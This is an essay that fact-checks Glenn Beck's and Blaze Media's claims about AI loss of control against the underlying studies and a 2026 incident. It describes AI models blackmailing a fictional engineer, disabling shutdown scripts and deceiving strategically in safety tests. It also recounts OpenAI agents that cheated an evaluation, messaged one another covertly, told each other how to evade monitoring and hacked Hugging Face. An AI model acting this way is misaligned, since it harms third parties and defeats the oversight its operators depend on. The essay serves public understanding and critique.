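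Mainstream outlets varied in how much of the test set-up they reported. On May 24, 2025, Fortune (2025) explained that the company was fictional and that the testers had prompted the model to think about the long term. A few days later, Fortune described headlines that "blared" that the model "will scheme". In June, it ran *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, a story by Urbain (2025) from the news agency AFP. The full headline mentioned stress tests, but the photo caption said only that Claude 4 had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". Some readers therefore missed the context well before Beck's outlets covered the subject.

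Beck's listeners got their fullest account from a guest, Tristan Harris. An undated Blaze Media write-up of the interview quotes him as saying that a model in a "simulated environment" had learned from company emails of an executive's affair, and that models resorted to blackmail in "96, I think, percent of cases". He said the evidence had appeared in the last six months, so the interview probably took place in the second half of 2025. His account is mostly sound, but 96% was the highest rate in the study, not the rate for AI models in general. He also said that the model "freaks out" and leaves notes for its future self, which resembles what Apollo saw in the early version of Claude Opus 4.

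Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia*, published on December 29, 2025, is shorter and more alarming. It summarises Beck's warning that the world will look very different within 18 months. One sentence contains three claims about what AI is already doing.

| Blaze Media's wording | What researchers had found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI "is blackmailing engineers in safety tests" | Claude Opus 4 did this in 84% of runs in one version of Anthropic's test | The engineer was fictional, and the model had no milder option |
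| It is "refusing shutdown commands to protect its own goals" | Some models disabled a shutdown script in Palisade's experiment | The researchers had given the models their task |
| It is "plotting deceptive strategies to escape oversight or achieve hidden objectives" | Apollo saw strategic deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic found little evidence of hidden goals in any version |

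The staff kept the most important qualifier, "in safety tests", but applied it only to the blackmail. They left out the rates, so readers could not tell whether one model did this in a particular set-up or AI does it generally. The present tense was also becoming outdated, because the results were from May and June and Anthropic had since released models that did not resort to blackmail in its test.

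The staff do not put the sentence in quotation marks or attribute it to Beck. He may have said something similar in the video clip that accompanied the summary, but he does not mention blackmail in the "quiet detonation" segment or in his interview with Max Tegmark, *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*. One can say only that his company told his audience about the blackmail under his name.

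Beck's February 2026 monologue on The Glenn Beck Program was more cautious than the summary. His advice, "Don't mistake output for agency," is close to the institute's complaint about reading human motives into text. His rule that people should judge an AI by what it does is hard to apply to the blackmail test, because the threat was only text in a simulation but would have been an act if sent to a real mailbox.

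After the three claims, Blaze Media's staff ask readers to imagine that their own AI assistant, with access to their bank account, contacts and emails, "gets you in its crosshairs". This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the model in Anthropic's test was also an assistant and found its blackmail material in emails. Lynch and colleagues also cite a real case from 2026, in which an agent published a personal attack on a software volunteer to pressure him into reversing a decision. But Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail under specific conditions. It faced replacement, had been told to think about its goals, and had no gentler way to influence the outcome. The staff mention none of these conditions, which readers need to judge how likely the imagined scenario is.

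The newsletter writer Kathleen Goble later dropped the remaining qualifier, "in safety tests". Her list summarising Beck's warning begins with the claim that "AI already blackmails engineers" and never mentions tests, which makes a result about a fictional engineer look like a report of real crimes. Her points follow almost the same order as the December summary, so she probably worked from that and not from the broadcast. Her newsletter also advertises a book she co-wrote in support of a constitutional amendment on AI like the one Beck had proposed.

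## From test results to loss of control

Beck's larger claim is that people could lose control of AI, which neither experiment shows by itself. He never set the argument out as a list, but across his broadcasts it has four steps:

1. AI models misbehave in safety tests.
2. They would also misbehave in real use.
3. They will soon be able to improve themselves.
4. People will then be unable to switch them off.

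The first step is sound, since o3 disabled a shutdown script and Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail. For the second, Beck's evidence in May 2025 was Palisade's warning about what might happen later if AI runs without human oversight. Most of what he has added since then concerns the opportunity for loss of control. Blaze Media noted in its write-up of one segment that a personal agent would need access to its owner's bank, calendar, emails, computer and phone. Beck expects such agents to spread as quickly as the iPhone did.

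On February 2, 2026, Beck used himself as an example on The Glenn Beck Program of why people would give AI agents that access. About 15 years earlier, he had warned listeners not to let a device scan their faces. He now uses Face ID because he got tired of typing passwords. This is a good argument that agents will be in a position to do harm, but it doesn't show that they will do any.

For the third and fourth steps, Beck relied heavily on Eric Schmidt.

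### Schmidt's talk and Beck's version

Much of the "quiet detonation" segment comes from Schmidt's 2025 TED talk. In Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI and Future*, the interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, calls the 2016 Go match a quiet moment when the Earth shifted and not everyone noticed. Sidhu also says that the ways of preventing "1984" often sound a lot like "1984". Beck used both ideas as his own. He accurately reported Schmidt's view that AI is underhyped and Schmidt's estimate that America needs another 90 gigawatts of power, the output of 90 nuclear plants.

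Beck made larger changes to the passage about unplugging. In a thought experiment, Schmidt asked the audience to imagine that they were all AI agents working in English, until one of them decided that a new computer language would be more efficient. He said the people watching should then unplug that agent, because they could not know whether it was doing something really bad or really amazing. Earlier in the talk, Schmidt had said that agents "typically speak English". Beck said on The Glenn Beck Program that AIs were already talking to one another, in a few cases in "languages, we don't understand". Schmidt did not say this, and Beck gave no other source for it.

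Schmidt also assumes people will be able to unplug AI. He listed several developments that the industry thinks should lead to a shutdown, such as self-improvement that people cannot control, direct access to weapons, and a system copying itself without permission. He had already told ABC News in December 2024 that someone must be ready to shut down AI that can improve itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. The idea that it would be too late by then comes from Beck. Beck's question about a data centre the size of a city may also come from misremembering Schmidt, who mentioned cities to convey how much electricity a data centre uses.

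Beck also said Schmidt was warning that "the time is almost up". Schmidt's warning was that a country six months behind in the race to superintelligence might bomb its rival's data centre because it had no other way to catch up. He thought this was probably five years away and said, "We have time." In his scenario the "good guy" was ahead, but Beck put China in the lead.

The two men would also disagree about the remedy. When Sidhu raised computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal to halt the development of autonomous agents, Schmidt called Bengio's concerns legitimate but said stopping doesn't work in a competitive global market. He wants guardrails and systems that people can observe. His testimony therefore supports Beck's warning about AI that nobody can follow, but not Beck's claim that people will be helpless or the ban Beck later backed.

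### The self-improvement forecast

Schmidt gave no date for recursive self-improvement in the talk. Beck himself predicted that it was "six months to a year away, maximum", and he introduced the forecast with "I think". That year ended around the end of May 2026.

Beck had described machines "improving themselves without us", and by that definition he was wrong, because people were still deciding which models to train and when to stop. In May and June 2026, as his deadline passed, OpenAI's staff were starting to train several new research models. After one of these caused serious trouble in July, they quarantined it and paused part of the training of models meant for release. In late August they still had their largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

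A weaker version of the forecast, that AI would help to build AI, is better supported, since OpenAI's staff use coding agents in their own work. But Schmidt was already talking in 2025 about companies creating a million AI programmers, so this hardly counts as a prediction.

Schmidt defined recursive self-improvement as a computer learning on its own without people knowing what it is learning. Part of that is uncomfortably close to what happened at OpenAI, where agents cheated in increasingly complex ways during one training run and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI worked this out only when it investigated the July incident.

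Beck's announcement in August 2026 that the singularity had arrived does little to support the forecast. His evidence, according to Blaze Media's summary, was Sam Altman's remark. Altman runs a company that sells AI, and he expects the singularity to be "hugely positive". OpenAI's pause in training is also hard to reconcile with Beck's image of a ship that cannot reverse its engines.

### The attack on Hugging Face

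The 2025 tests did not show whether models would behave similarly outside a staged scenario. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from end to end. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

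OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using 898 tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead, they found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and started looking for answers on other companies' systems. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face and about 1,200 that exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

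OpenAI's explanation resembles the one Palisade came to favour for shutdown resistance. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Most had already got the required answer by cheating, but some had read online that the test also checked how an agent got its answer, so they carried on with the attack. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the extra hacking gained them nothing. One agent paused because it lacked permission to attack a real company, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

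This is better evidence for Beck's second step than anything from 2025, because nobody had designed the situation to tempt the models into misbehaving and the victim was real. But it wasn't ordinary use, since OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had run them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. That comparison doesn't measure how often agents cheat at everyday work, but it shows how much the rate depends on the conditions. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, according to a broadcast on Iowa PBS.

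The incident also supports Palisade's warning about human oversight. OpenAI had a monitoring system that would have caught the agents more than a day before the break-in, but did not run it on these tests. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet in late May. A security tool also raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

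Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, attributes this to OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering. She calls the talk of machines with intentions "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI escape blame while making its models look powerful. OpenAI's own account supports her claim that precautions were missing. But the precautions were necessary because the agents did things nobody had asked them to do, which is what matters for Beck's argument.

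Beck discussed AI systems "escaping containment" on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a summary of that day's episode of The Glenn Beck Program. He was probably talking about this incident, although the summary does not name it. That phrase and the description of the stories as "terrifying" may be his staff's words rather than his own.

### Switching AI off

Beck worried in May 2025 that society might depend on AI, and that people would not understand the consequences of unplugging it. Like most of his reasons for thinking that people might be unable to switch AI off, these do not involve a machine that resists. Dependence is the more persuasive reason, because a bank that runs on AI agents might find it ruinous to stop them, even if they are obedient.

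The Hugging Face incident also suggests that people may not notice what agents are doing in time to stop them. OpenAI's staff could stop the agents' test runs, and began to do so on July 19, after a security alert. By then agents had been leaving one another messages, on and off, since May. Staff had wiped the message board by accident while repairing a server, and the agents had set up another. Most of the messages OpenAI has published are in clipped but readable English. People missed them because the staff handling the response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI now accepts that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

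Beck had described something like this in his February 2 monologue on The Glenn Beck Program. He said the greatest danger today was "that we will fall asleep first", not that machines would wake up. He compared this to the early days of industry, when, he said, people feared that machines would come alive but the real disasters came from human abdication. He urged listeners not to hand their lives over to agents, however tempting.

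In his monologue, Beck misdescribed Palisade's shutdown experiment. He said that the researchers had told the model to prepare for a shutdown at midnight, and that "It hid." The test had no midnight deadline, and o3 did not hide.

Beck's test for a real awakening, that an AI would act even when doing so harmed it, has also become hard to apply. On PBS's *Washington Week with The Atlantic full episode, 9/4/26* (2026), the journalist Josh Tyrangiel described OpenAI agents that acted as "sacrificial lambs", telling other agents how monitoring software had caught them so that the others could avoid it. The agents wrote about this as altruism. Their behavior might pass Beck's test, but they were more likely borrowing human language about sacrifice, which he had warned about, and it isn't clear that losing a test run harms an AI.

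Beck was far less measured in a May 2026 interview with his fellow BlazeTV host Allie Beth Stuckey. He told her that people would never be able to control superintelligence and that "Everything we would do is a baby gate," according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026). This is consistent with the monologue, which was about the agents of the day and in which he said that a true awakening would come eventually. But the support for the two claims is very different. Anyone can check the monologue's claim that people are handing their decisions to agents. The baby gate is only an analogy, and tests of o3 or Claude Opus 4 cannot establish what a vastly more capable system would do.

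In the same interview, Beck said an unnamed contact high up in the technology world believed governments would forbid superintelligence as it got closer. The contact thought that if developers refused to comply, countries such as Russia and China might start killing people who wanted to build it. Listeners cannot check this. But if superintelligence cannot be controlled once it exists, action has to come before anyone builds it, which Beck had already asked for.

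### The petition and the amendment

In October 2025, Beck signed a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. He read out the names of other signatories, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the Democratic foreign-policy official Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

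In *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Beck repeatedly asked the physicist Max Tegmark how anyone could stop superintelligence while China was also rushing towards it. Tegmark answered that there are two races, one for economic and military dominance and the other a "suicide race" to build something neither country could control. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war without trusting each other, he said, because each knew it would be suicide. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party likes control too much to give it to a machine. He also argued that societies have kept human cloning off the market despite the money in it, and that China had jailed a scientist who tried it. Tegmark probably meant He Jiankui, who edited the genes of embryos but did not clone anyone.

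Neither Tegmark nor Schmidt brought up the shutdown or blackmail tests. The tests give the petition some support, because it demands evidence of control before anyone builds superintelligence, and developers could not guarantee that even much weaker models would follow instructions. But the tests have no bearing on whether a ban would hold, which is what the two men disagree about. Someone impressed by how far Anthropic reduced blackmail in its own test could even draw the opposite conclusion, that developers learn to control AI by building it and fixing what goes wrong.

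Beck also proposes a constitutional amendment, which he wrote and Blaze Media published in December 2025. It would bar AI from being a legal person, holding civil rights, suing or being sued. Congress and the states could enforce it, and people could still use AI in commerce, science, education and defence. Beck expects AI companies to campaign for AI rights, "because if it has civil rights, no one can shut it down".

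The staff mentioned the blackmail and shutdown tests a few paragraphs before the amendment, but the two are only weakly connected. o3 had no legal rights when it disabled the script. The amendment could stop a court from blocking a shutdown on behalf of an AI, but it would not stop a model from blocking one itself, force a company to carry one out, or prohibit superintelligence. Its most practical effect might be to make it harder for a company to blame its software for something like the Hugging Face attack, because nobody could sue an AI.

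### Conservatives who doubt the alarm

Conservatives disagree about all this, and some of the doubters write for Beck's own company, Blaze Media. When Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill against superintelligence in 2026, *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (Chapados, 2026) said the bill might be "a classic case of bloated leftism", though Beck had signed a petition for a ban less than a year earlier. *Now they're saying the AIs built 'secret civilizations'* (Poulos, 2026) responded to the more excited talk about the Hugging Face incident under a line urging readers to "pause the AI freakout" and focus on the nation's soul. Republican Senator Josh Hawley took the danger seriously enough to open an investigation, which Blaze Media covered in *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (Laidlaw, 2026), with a line asking how much of the danger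 was real and how much "manufactured".

In *People Are Scared of AI for the Wrong Reasons*, published on the conservative site Hot Air, Strom (2026) took a middle position and called for focusing on safety and regulation instead of science-fiction scenarios.

The bluntest criticism appeared on the website of a Dallas station that carries Beck's programme. In Talk Radio 1190's *Legion of Doom* (2026), Larry Ward, the head of a technology firm, calls the warnings "fear porn" and accuses Democrats of exploiting real anxieties, as he believes they did over COVID and climate change. The article also suggests that slowing new development could strengthen the biggest AI companies' hold on the industry. It cites the Fox News columnist David Marcus, who thinks the technology industry promotes doomsday stories to distract from problems such as young people's addiction to social media. President Trump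 wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Ward and Marcus mostly question the motives of the people who raise the alarm. Those doubts are fair for OpenAI, and for Beck, who has chatbots to sell. But they don't refute the evidence, since Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack and reported it before OpenAI had publicly linked its own agents to the attack. The alarm also isn't limited to one party. Tyrangiel said on PBS that Bannon is aligned with Sanders on AI.

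Ward's view is also closer to Beck's than his tone suggests. He wants AI to serve humanity, not the other way around. Beck had told listeners at the end of the Tegmark interview that AI is nothing to fear if "you are the master".
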